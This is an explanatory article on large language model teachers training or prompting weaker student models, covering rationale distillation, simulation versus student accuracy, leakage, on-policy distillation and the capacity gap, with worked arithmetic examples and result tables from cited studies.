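# Large language model teachers explaining to weaker student models

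## Teachers, students and two ways to score an explanation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its prompt (the text it receives before it begins). Models with more weights usually answer hard questions better, but they cost more to run. Since 2022, researchers have used large models to help small ones by having the large model write out how to reach an answer and giving that text to the small model. Some researchers score these explanations by how many more questions the small model then answers correctly. Others score them by how much better a reader of the explanation can predict the large model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

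A school arithmetic problem shows the basic arrangement. A tube of toothpaste holds 105 grams. Anne's father uses 3 grams per brushing, her mother uses 2, and Anne and her brother use 1 each. Everyone brushes three times a day. How many days will the tube last?

Suppose a small model takes the last figure as 1 gram for the two children together. It adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6 grams a round, multiplies by three to get 18 grams a day, and divides 105 by 18 to get a little under six days. Only the first step is wrong. Now suppose a larger model supplies that step, writing that Anne and her brother use 1 + 1 = 2 grams. The small model continues from there, getting 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 grams a round, 21 grams a day, and the correct answer of 105 / 21 = 5 days. The failed attempt is invented for illustration, but the guided solution comes from *First-Step Advantage* (Jain, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which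 uses it as an example of its method, in which a large model writes the first step and a small one finishes.

Real failures can look less tidy. Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, describe a model with 7 billion weights working on a harder mathematics problem. Alone, it makes derivations that are correct line by line, misses a constraint on the problem as a whole, and stalls, repeatedly writing phrases such as "getting stuck here". With seven hints from the much larger GPT-5.2 it reaches the correct answer. (Human experts had checked the hints and rewritten them where necessary, so the help was not purely a machine's.)

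The *teacher* is the model that writes the explanation, and the *student* is the model that trains on it or reads it. The teacher is usually the stronger model, but some experiments pair a weak teacher with a strong student. A *rationale* is a written explanation, or a series of reasoning steps, attached to an answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer are a *chain of thought*, but a rationale can also come after the answer, as a justification. The *gold answer* is the one the dataset counts as correct, here 5 days.

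### Two routes into the student

An explanation can reach a student through its weights or through its prompt.

The first route is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) use a form of fine-tuning called rationale distillation. A large teacher writes rationales for a set of training questions, and a small student is then trained to produce the rationale and the answer from the question. This training adjusts the student's weights to make such text more probable. Afterward, the student no longer needs the teacher and can write its own reasoning when given only a new question.

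The second route puts the explanation in the prompt when the student answers, without changing the student's weights. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, use two almost identical student prompts. Both give a few solved examples and then the test question. In one, the student writes a rationale and an answer. In the other, the teacher's rationale replaces the student's, and the student writes only the answer.

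In a variant of the prompt route, which Saha and colleagues also test, the prompt contains worked examples in which the teacher explains other questions, and the student then answers a new question without an explanation. The student's weights do not change, but it has to apply something from the explained questions to the new one, much as a fine-tuned student does. So it helps to know both which route an experiment used and whether the student could see an explanation of the question it was scored on.

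### Two scores and a gain

Suppose there are $N$ test questions. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the gold answer, $t_i$ the teacher's answer and $s_i$ the student's answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. *Student accuracy* is the share of questions on which the student gives the gold answer:

$$\text{student accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i = y_i]$$

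*Simulation accuracy* is the share on which the student gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{simulation accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i]$$

If the teacher had wrongly concluded that the toothpaste lasts six days, the first formula would give a student a point only for answering "five", and the second only for answering "six". The formulas differ only on questions the teacher gets wrong, but those questions can make them rank the same explanations differently.

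Neither number says much about an explanation by itself. A good student may answer most of the questions without help, and a reader may guess what a model will say from the question alone. The value of an explanation $e$ is therefore a difference:

$$\text{gain}(e) = A(\text{student with } e) - A(\text{student without } e)$$

Here $A$ is either of the two scores, and the student and test questions are the same with and without explanations. In a hypothetical example, a student that scores 60% alone and 68% with explanations has a gain of 8 percentage points. The gain can be negative, since a bad explanation can lead the student away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

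*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes an example of an explanation improving a prediction. One model predicts how another will answer a follow-up question about a passage, given the passage, an earlier question and the other model's answer to it. The follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guesses 1890. With an explanation that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it switches to "no answer", which is what the other model gave.

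Studies define the "without explanation" condition differently, so equal gains in two studies may not measure the same thing. In Saha and colleagues' work, the unaided student still reasons in writing, so the gain measures the teacher's rationale against the student's own. Hong and Roth remove only the explanation. Ho and colleagues compare students fine-tuned on rationales with several baselines, including students fine-tuned on answers alone.

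The gain also depends on the student. An explanation that corrects one model's mistake may add nothing to what another model already knows. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out that the measured value depends on which student is used, how it learns and how many examples it learns from. They suggest averaging over a range of students, and in practice use a small, varied set.

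### Why predict a decision-maker?

The reason to raise a student's accuracy is clear, but it is less obvious why anyone would want a student that copies its teacher's errors. Pruthi and colleagues answer with the example of graduate admissions. A committee accepts or rejects applicants by a rule that outsiders cannot see. Future applicants want to know that rule, and they can study earlier applicants' profiles and outcomes to try to predict the committee's next decision. Simulation accuracy is how well they predict these decisions, with the committee as the teacher and the applicants as students.

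Now suppose the committee had attached a reason to each past decision. Good reasons should help the applicants predict new decisions better than the outcomes alone did, and Pruthi and colleagues measure the reasons by the size of that improvement. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, because it fits every rejection equally well.

It doesn't matter here whether the committee chooses well. If it put too much weight on test scores and turned away people who would have flourished, an applicant who had noticed this would predict its decisions better than one who was excellent at judging talent. The formal version of the framework therefore contains no gold answers. The student trains on the teacher's decisions, and the test compares its answers with the teacher's. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that the illustration simplifies by treating each decision as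 if it depended only on that application and not on the competition.

Anyone deciding when to rely on a language model is in roughly the applicant's position. Knowing the right answers is useful, but it does not tell them which questions this model will get wrong.

### Where the two aims come from

Cost was the first reason for trying to make small models capable. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, at first worked well only in models with hundreds of billions of weights, which Ho and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive to deploy at scale. They set out to get the same behaviour from models small enough to use widely. More than three years later, Hossain and colleagues give a similar motive and add that small models are often preferable in education and wherever computing resources are short. Ho and colleagues relate their method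 to knowledge distillation, an older technique for training a small model from a large one while keeping most of its accuracy. They see their method as different because they want to pass on the habit of working through intermediate steps more than the teacher's particular outputs.

The other aim grew out of dissatisfaction with how explanations were scored. Models could already write fluent reasons for their answers, and researchers mostly scored those reasons by their resemblance to human-written ones. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, object that this can reward explanations that don't account for the model's output. If the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation arguing for A will look more like the human one, but it won't explain why the model predicted B. They propose testing *simulatability* instead, meaning whether an observer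 can use the explanation to predict the model's output. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define it in much the same way, as the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. The terms vary between papers (theirs has a "task model" and a "simulator" where others have a teacher and a student), but the roles correspond.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a high simulation score shows. Saha and colleagues, who discuss both aims and choose the first for their own work, describe simulatability as a measure of faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Poché and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which concerns the inside of the model, from simulatability, which concerns whether the explanation is useful to the person or program reading it. The second reading is safer,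 because an explanation could describe a model's usual behavior well enough for prediction and still be wrong about the mechanism behind it.

Either aim can go with either route into the student, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| | Scored against the gold answer | Scored against the teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation used in fine-tuning | Ho and colleagues | Pruthi and colleagues |
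| Explanation in the prompt | Saha and colleagues; Jain and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | Hong and Roth; Poché and colleagues |

The explanations in Pruthi and colleagues' work are mostly highlighted words rather than sentences, such as "poorly acted" in a film review that the teacher classed as negative. The more recent *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tests whether one model's written reasoning leads other models to the same behaviour. It belongs near the lower right-hand cell of the table, and it too measures agreement rather than correctness.

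### Leakage

Both scores are vulnerable to *leakage*, in which the explanation gives away the answer, so a high score may show only that the student copied it. For example, a classifier reads a biography and labels its subject "surgeon", and the explanation is just the word "surgeon". This example is adapted from a deliberately empty baseline that Poché and colleagues built to expose the problem.

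Hase and colleagues test for leakage by showing an observer the explanation without the question. If the observer can still name the model's answer, the explanation leaks. They do not treat this as a fault in itself, because sensible explanations often leak. In one of their examples, about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This gives both the answer, exhaustion, and a reason for it. When an explanation does both, it is hard to tell how much of the observer's success came from the reason.

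The problem is acute in arithmetic because the last line of a full solution is the answer. A student that read the whole toothpaste calculation could score a point by repeating the 5. For this reason, Jain and colleagues stop their teacher after one equation, and Saha and colleagues give the student only the first step of the rationale on math questions.

Leakage can also be invisible to a casual reader. Pruthi and colleagues describe a teacher that highlights the first word of a text whenever its verdict is negative and the second word whenever it is positive. A student that had picked up the code could predict every verdict without understanding any of them. They therefore let the student see explanations only during training, so that it has nothing to decode at test time. They acknowledge that a teacher could still transmit all of its weights as its explanation, and the student would then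 simulate it perfectly. To prevent this, they allow only forms of explanation that people can read, and they include students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, for which the copied weights would be useless.

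## Training a small model on a large model's written reasoning

Ho and colleagues do rationale distillation in three steps that most later work keeps. The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, a filter removes the examples where the teacher's answer is wrong, and the student trains on the rest.

### Writing and filtering the rationales

Ho and colleagues get the rationales by adding "Let's think step by step" after each question. Their teacher, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, then writes out its reasoning before it answers. A program discards the example if the teacher's answer differs from the gold answer.

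Discarding rationales that reach a wrong answer can remove a lot of training data. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, as a teacher for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. PaLM answered only 60% correctly. Putting the correct answer in the prompt and asking for the reasoning raised the figure to 79%, which left 5,337 of 6,725 training examples. A comparison of sample rationales written with and without the answer showed that most of the benefit came from PaLM repairing a missing or wrong step, rather than copying the answer onto the end of the same faulty reasoning.

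The filter also removes the hardest questions, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEAL* that a student could learn the most from these. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed on about 13% of hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 64 attempts at each. In HEAL, the teacher returns to an early point in a failed solution where its uncertainty jumped, then continues with a hint based on the correct answer. This raised a 14-billion-weight student's average score on five benchmarks to 58.9%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary filtering with the same number of teacher attempts. Because a teacher that knows the answer can write a rationale that just cites it, HEAL discards the fifth of these rationales that look most like shortcuts. Without that step, the student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54% to 42%.

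A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Ho and colleagues read solutions in which the teacher had correctly answered multiple-choice questions about dates, and found reasoning errors in 28% of them. They removed the faulty solutions by hand, which cut the training set from 170 examples to 123. A student trained on the cleaned set scored 55%, compared with 60% for one trained on the full set. A student trained on 123 uncleaned examples scored only 50%, so cleaning helped when the sets were the same size, but the extra examples helped more. The test had only 111 questions, so the difference between 55% and 60% is six questions.

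### The loss

Fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how improbable the student finds the text it should produce. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question $x$, a rationale $r$ made of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, Zhang and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\sum_{t}\log P_S(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}_{\text{rationale term}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{k}\log P_S(a_k \mid x, r, a_{<k})}_{\text{answer term}}$$

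$P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to a token, and $r_{<t}$ is the rationale tokens before token $t$. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it probability 0.9, 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

The rationale term penalises the student for assigning low probability to the teacher's next token, given the question and the rationale so far. The answer term does the same for the answer, given the question and the whole rationale. The answer term is usually much smaller, because an answer may be a single token while the rationale has a hundred, and the last line of the rationale often already states the answer. The student therefore mostly learns to write the teacher's reasoning.

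This formula does not include the gold answer. The loss rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's text, right or wrong, which is closer to simulation accuracy than to student accuracy. The gold answer is used in the filter, which keeps only the examples where the teacher's answer matches it. Training on these examples therefore does not distinguish between learning to give the teacher's answer and learning to give the gold answer.

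### One question as training text

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate their method in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* with a question about carpet. Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more she needs for a room that measures 11 feet by 15 feet. They write the answer as (11 × 15) − 16, which equals 149 square feet. The same question can become training text in three ways.

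| Scheme | What the student reads | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Jesse's room is 11 feet by 15 feet. She has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need? | (11 × 15) − 16 |
| Rationale, then answer | The same question | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. |
| Two tasks: answer | "Label", then the same question | (11 × 15) − 16 |
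| Two tasks: rationale | "Rationale", then the same question | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. |

Ho et al. and Magister et al. use the second scheme, which trains with the loss above. The student has to write out its reasoning at test time, which takes longer and gives it more chances to make mistakes, but it can use each intermediate result in the next step.

Hsieh and colleagues propose the two-task scheme. Each question appears twice, and a word at the front tells the student which text to produce. The loss is

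$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts. This looks like the earlier sum, but the answer term is different. It now uses $P_S(a \mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the question alone, where the earlier formula used $P_S(a \mid x, r)$. At test time the student gets only the "label" prompt and answers directly, without writing a rationale. The rationales can help only indirectly, because the same weights learn both tasks. Hsieh and colleagues' argument is that a rationale states useful facts outright, such as the formula for area, which a small model might otherwise need many question-and-answer pairs to pick up.

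They compared all three schemes on the 220-million-weight version of T5, a family of small Google models. On ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, the student scored 43.6% with answers only, 43.5% with the rationale first and 49.6% with two tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores were 62.2%, 61.4% and 63.3%. So for a student this small, writing the rationale first made almost no difference on ANLI and slightly lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, while the two-task scheme improved both scores. The two-task scheme also did best on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, scoring 65.5% against 62.6% for answers only, but that test had only 200 questions, so the gain is about six more correct answers.

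### The founding experiments

These three papers appeared between December 2022 and May 2023, and much of the later work followed their pattern. All three compare students trained on rationales with students trained on answers alone, and the results are more mixed than the abstracts suggest.

| Study | Student | Task | Answers only (%) | With rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | T5, 220 million weights | ANLI | 43.6 | 49.6 |
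| Hsieh and colleagues | T5, 220 million | CommonsenseQA | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | MultiArith | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | SVAMP | 20.7 | 12.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | CommonsenseQA | 76.2 | 56.8 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5, 11 billion | GSM8K | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5, 11 billion | StrategyQA | 68.1 | 67.2 |

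Hsieh and colleagues mainly wanted to save data and computation. With PaLM's rationales, the smallest T5 needed only an eighth of e-SNLI, a large dataset of the same kind as ANLI, to beat a student trained on the whole dataset's answers alone. On ANLI, a T5 with 770 million weights, trained on 80% of the data, outscored PaLM, which is 700 times larger. That comparison favours the student, because it had trained for this one task while PaLM had seen about ten examples in its prompt. The quality of the teacher mattered somewhat. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, raised the smallest student's ANLI score by 4.6 points, compared with 6 points for PaLM's.

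Ho and colleagues tested the widest range of tasks. Their 6.7-billion-parameter student did better when trained on rationales on seven of twelve tasks and worse on the other five. The gains were large on puzzles with a regular structure, such as tracking which person holds which object after a series of swaps (34% to 64%). The losses were mostly on arithmetic and commonsense questions. In the student's arithmetic answers, the researchers often found sensible reasoning with a calculation error partway through.

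Increasing the number of different rationales per training question to 64 raised the same student's score from 33% to 53% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 13% to 30% on SVAMP, which put it ahead of answer-only training on both. The student did well on MultiArith partly because many of the dataset's questions share a template. When Ho and colleagues kept the test templates out of training, the student with one rationale per question scored 21% instead of 34%, still far above its 5% without any training.

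Magister and colleagues used a program to redo every calculation in the student's output, so that they could assess its reasoning separately from its arithmetic. This raised their T5 student's score on GSM8K from 22% to 38%, so poor arithmetic had been hiding a good part of what it had learned. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, training on PaLM's rationales slightly lowered the student's score. (In the text, they attribute a rise to 72% to this method, but in their results table that score comes from training on rationales supplied with the dataset.) They suggest that small models lack the facts these questions require. A rationale can show a student how to combine facts, but the student still has to know the facts that a new question requires.

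### Distilling long reasoning

The rationales in those experiments were a few sentences long. Current practice uses much longer ones, written by models that have learned to reason at length. A well-known example is the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company first trained a version by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's attempts at problems when they earn a reward, here mostly for correct final answers. During training, its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait".

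DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the company fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 samples, including 600,000 reasoning samples. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-weight model directly by reinforcement learning. At that size, training on the stronger model's reasoning worked much better. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the directly trained one solved 47.0%.

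Distilling long reasoning has since become the main approach, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The method is the same, except that the rationale term now runs over thousands of tokens. In 2022 a small model could barely do multi-step problems, so almost any reasoning it learned was a gain. But today's small models have often had a lot of training in mathematics before distillation starts, and distillation can make them worse.

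Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, checked this by including the student's score before distillation, a comparison earlier studies had left out. They trained Qwen2.5 students of six sizes on rationales for mathematics problems, and most scored lower after distillation than before. Kim and colleagues, whose three students had between 0.5 and 1 billion weights, found the same drop in 41 of the 54 student-teacher combinations they tried. Very small students have particular difficulty with long solutions from strong teachers, but Kim and colleagues' students often lost accuracy even with a teacher that wrote short ones.

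Distillation still works when the teacher is much better at the task than the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and distillation gave consistent gains on 10 or 11 of them, depending on the pair of teachers. Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary recipe as a baseline, training on AIME problems from earlier years, and it raised their 14-billion-weight student's average from 40.6% to 49.3%. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle why the other students got worse, but they suggest several possible causes, including forgetting and a mismatch between the teacher's and student's styles of reasoning. Anyone using the recipe should test the student before training as well as after.

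### Making the rationales consistent

A teacher model may solve one rate problem by finding the rate per hour and a similar one by estimating a total and subtracting. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a student of such a teacher to an apprentice chef who sees a different recipe for the same dish every day. The paper's method, D-RPC, tries to make the teacher solve similar problems in similar ways.

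The teacher, GPT-5.1, sorts the training questions by type and solves a sample of 5%. It writes a short outline for each sampled question, such as "compute the unit rate, then combine quantities", and a program groups these outlines into a bank. For every training question, the program then retrieves the best-matching outlines, and the teacher picks one and writes a full rationale that follows it. If the teacher finds a new outline that leads to a correct answer, it can be added to the bank. The student trains on the outline, rationale and answer together, and has no access to the bank at test time.

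Yang and colleagues compared D-RPC with other ways of writing the rationales on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, D-RPC averaged 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for the best alternative, plain step-by-step rationales. With the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, it averaged 73.2%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative. D-RPC needs about twice as many calls to the teacher as plain rationales.

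However, their own control experiments cast doubt on this explanation. In one, they kept D-RPC's prompt and output format but gave the teacher no outlines, and its rationales became far more varied. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, D-RPC's 9,922 rationales had followed only 435 distinct sequences of steps, while the 9,609 rationales written without outlines followed 4,495. If consistency were the main benefit, students trained on the more varied rationales should have done much worse, but their performance barely fell.

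| Rationales for training | AQUA, Llama (%) | AQUA, Qwen (%) | MATH, Llama (%) | MATH, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 64.0 | 59.9 | 41.6 | 49.2 |
| D-RPC's format, no outlines | 66.5 | 72.2 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| Full D-RPC | 67.5 | 74.8 | 48.8 | 59.7 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the outlines made no difference. On AQUA, they added one to two and a half percentage points, or at most about six of the 254 test questions. Most of D-RPC's advantage over plain rationales seems to come from the format of the teacher's rationales, and the evidence that consistency helps is weak.

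D-RPC also differs from the standard method in keeping rationales that end in wrong answers. Filtering them out slightly lowered the AQUA scores and slightly raised the MATH scores.

### On-policy distillation

All of these methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the student learns in situations the teacher tends to get into, which may not be the ones the student gets into itself. During training, the student always predicts the next token after a correct beginning. If it makes a mistake in its second line at test time, it has to continue from a kind of text it has rarely trained on.

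On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes a solution, and the teacher reads it and scores every token. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the score in its most common form, for a token $y_t$ that the student has written after the text $y_{<t}$:

$$A_t = \log P_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$P_T$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the same token at the same position. The score is positive if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and negative if it is lower. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores.

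Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the student working on the toothpaste problem writes that the two children together use "1" gram, and that it gave the token "1" a probability of 0.6. The teacher gives the same token a probability of 0.02. The score is log 0.02 − log 0.6, or about −3.4, so training makes the student less likely to write that token. The student then adds 3, 2 and 1 and writes "6". The addition is correct even though it uses the wrong numbers, so the teacher might give "6" a probability of 0.95 where the student gave it 0.7, for a score of about +0.3. Training therefore penalizes the misreading but not the addition, whereas a reward for the final answer would have penalized the whole solution.

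When a student is trained on the teacher's probability for each token, the teacher writes no text and so explains nothing to the student. This method also needs access to those probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their best models, while rationale distillation needs only the teacher's text. Training on probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

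Where it is possible, on-policy distillation can be very efficient. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced it for language models, tested teachers and students of the same size, with only the teacher trained on GSM8K. The students became more accurate than the teacher, and those that learned from their own attempts did best. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that Thinking Machines used the method to reach 70% on the 2024 AIME with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. The method is now a core part of how developers finish training their models, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The same paper finds that even when the teacher scores higher than the student, distillation succeeds only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the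 teacher can do something that the student's training has not already covered.

### What the recipe leaves out

In the standard recipe, the teacher writes its rationales without any information about the student. A student that cannot add and one that misreads the word "each" would get the same solution to the toothpaste problem. The loss adjusts for this a little, since tokens that the student already predicts well contribute almost nothing to it, but it cannot supply explanation that the teacher left out. If the teacher covers the children's toothpaste in half a line, the student that misreads "each" gets only that half line on the one point it misunderstands.

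Refinements of this method still do not adapt the teacher's explanations to the student. Zhang and colleagues call a problem hard when the teacher often fails at it, regardless of whether the student can solve it. Yang and colleagues choose an outline by how well it matches the question, and suggest taking the student's learning needs into account later. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers and for qualities such as readable language and helpfulness, but not for how much another model learned from its reasoning. On-policy distillation responds to the student's own mistakes, but it can only mark them, without explaining them.

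## Which explanations a small model can learn from

A correct rationale can still teach a small student poorly if it skips a step the student needs or is too long and involved to imitate. According to *Teach Small Models to Reason* (2025), direct distillation can fail because students struggle with reasoning that is too complex and gain little from solutions that are too compact. The paper proposes training the student first to solve problems internally and then to write out its reasoning.

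### The capacity gap

Distillation can work worse when the teacher is far more capable than the student, a finding called the *capacity gap*. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared a teacher with 3 billion weights to one with 72 billion, and also compared two teachers with 32 billion weights each, one that wrote short solutions and one that wrote long ones. Students with up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from the larger teacher or the longer solutions, and they learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning.

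*Through the Valley* (2025) reports that some very small models did not regain their original scores even after training on 220,000 long solutions. It attributes this to accumulating errors. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. This is a worst case, because models that reason at length correct some of their mistakes. But a small student may learn to write long solutions without learning to check its work.

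Small students can also reach the length limit before finishing an answer. Kim and colleagues made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a long-reasoning model with those of a short-answer model. As the teachers' solutions got shorter, the students' accuracy rose, mostly because they finished more answers within the limit. Accuracy among finished answers usually fell as the solutions got shorter, although the students of the most long-winded teachers had finished fewer and easier problems. How much long solutions hurt a student therefore depends partly on the length limit.

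### Re-examining the gap

Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the gap exists, but ask how much it matters to someone choosing a teacher. Because distillation had made most students worse at mathematics, they compared teachers on the 15 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection where the teachers were far ahead of the students.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also changed the training data. Li, Yue and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved, so that both sets of solutions covered the same questions. This isolates the effect of how the solutions are written, but it discards the extra problems a stronger teacher can solve, which nobody would do in practice. Kajitsuka and colleagues instead let each teacher keep all its correct solutions. They also left out students larger than their teacher.

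If the capacity gap mattered most, the smallest students should do better with the weaker teacher, and this advantage should shrink or reverse as students grow. Among the tasks where distillation helped, this pattern appeared on 8 of 11 when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion weights, but on only 2 of 10 when the teachers differed in the length of their solutions. With teachers of different sizes from Google's Gemma family, it appeared on 1 of 5.

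Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher only when distillation helps and the teachers' own scores are far apart. Their main evidence comes from two tasks, completing sequences of brackets and sorting words. On the bracket task, the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49 of the 150 training problems and the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90. The larger teacher's students scored 18.5 percentage points higher on average. When both training sets were cut to the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the gap fell to 3.25 points, so most of the larger teacher's advantage came from explaining more problems.

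The same change affects the averages over all 15 tasks and four student sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

| Teacher | Student accuracy, all the teacher's correct solutions (%) | Student accuracy, only problems both teachers solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| 72 billion weights | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| 32 billion, short solutions | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| 32 billion, long solutions | 69.1 | 66.1 |

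The smaller teacher was slightly ahead of the larger one when both were limited to the same problems, but behind when all the data was used. These differences are small, and most come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, but they suggest how both studies could be right about teacher size. A larger teacher's solution to a given problem may be no easier to learn from than a smaller teacher's, but the larger teacher may still be the better choice because it solves more problems.

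The result for length fits less well with the earlier study. The long-reasoning teacher did better in both columns. When Kajitsuka and colleagues capped the length of the students' answers, the short-solution teacher did better in some cases, but the smallest student still did better with the long-reasoning teacher at every cap. The tasks differ from competition mathematics, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is evidence against a general rule that small students need short solutions.

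Li, Yue and colleagues proposed a remedy called mix distillation, which trains the student on solutions from both teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that, with the published settings, mix distillation updated the student's weights only a tenth as many times as ordinary distillation. When they cut ordinary distillation to the same number of updates, using a student with 7 billion weights, it worked as well as mix distillation or better. Training was harming the student in this setting, and much of the apparent benefit of mixing had come from training less.

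### Rationale difficulty

A teacher's size and the length of its solutions roughly indicate whether a student can use a particular rationale. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure this directly in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* with MoRSD, a method that scores a rationale by how much it helps the untrained student predict the gold answer.

The score uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a question $x$, a rationale $r$ and a gold answer $y$ made of $M$ tokens, the student's perplexity with the rationale is

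$$\text{PPL}_S(y \mid x, r) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_S(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})\right)$$

and *rationale difficulty* is the ratio of the perplexities with and without the rationale:

$$\text{RD}(r, x) = \frac{\text{PPL}_S(y \mid x, r)}{\text{PPL}_S(y \mid x)}$$

The rationale makes the gold answer less surprising if the value is below 1 and more surprising if it is above 1. The name is slightly misleading, because a hard question can have a rationale with very low difficulty.

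If the answer is a single token, its perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gives "5" a probability of 0.1 after reading the toothpaste problem, for a perplexity of 10. A one-line rationale raises the probability to 0.2, for a perplexity of 5 and a difficulty of 0.5. A rationale that spells out the children's share raises it to 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25 and a difficulty of 0.125. A confusing rationale lowers it to 0.05, for a perplexity of 20 and a difficulty of 2. If a stronger student already gave "5" a probability of 0.5 and the second rationale also raised it to 0.8, that rationale would have a difficulty of 0.625.

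MoRSD applies this score after two other filters. The teacher, a version of GPT-3, writes several rationales for each question. The first filter removes enough rationales with wrong answers to reach a chosen accuracy. The second finds the two rationales for a question that share the most three-word sequences and discards one at random, repeating until six remain. The student then trains on the three with the lowest difficulty scores. Since these rationales all explain the same question, the score's denominator is the same for each, and the choice depends only on the perplexity with the rationale.

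Yan and colleagues tested students from the Flan-T5 family and report an average improvement of 4.6% over the baseline. The student with 250 million weights matched or beat ordinary rationale distillation on all eight tasks in their results table. About two thirds of its total gain came from one task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, where its score rose from 67% to nearly 100%.

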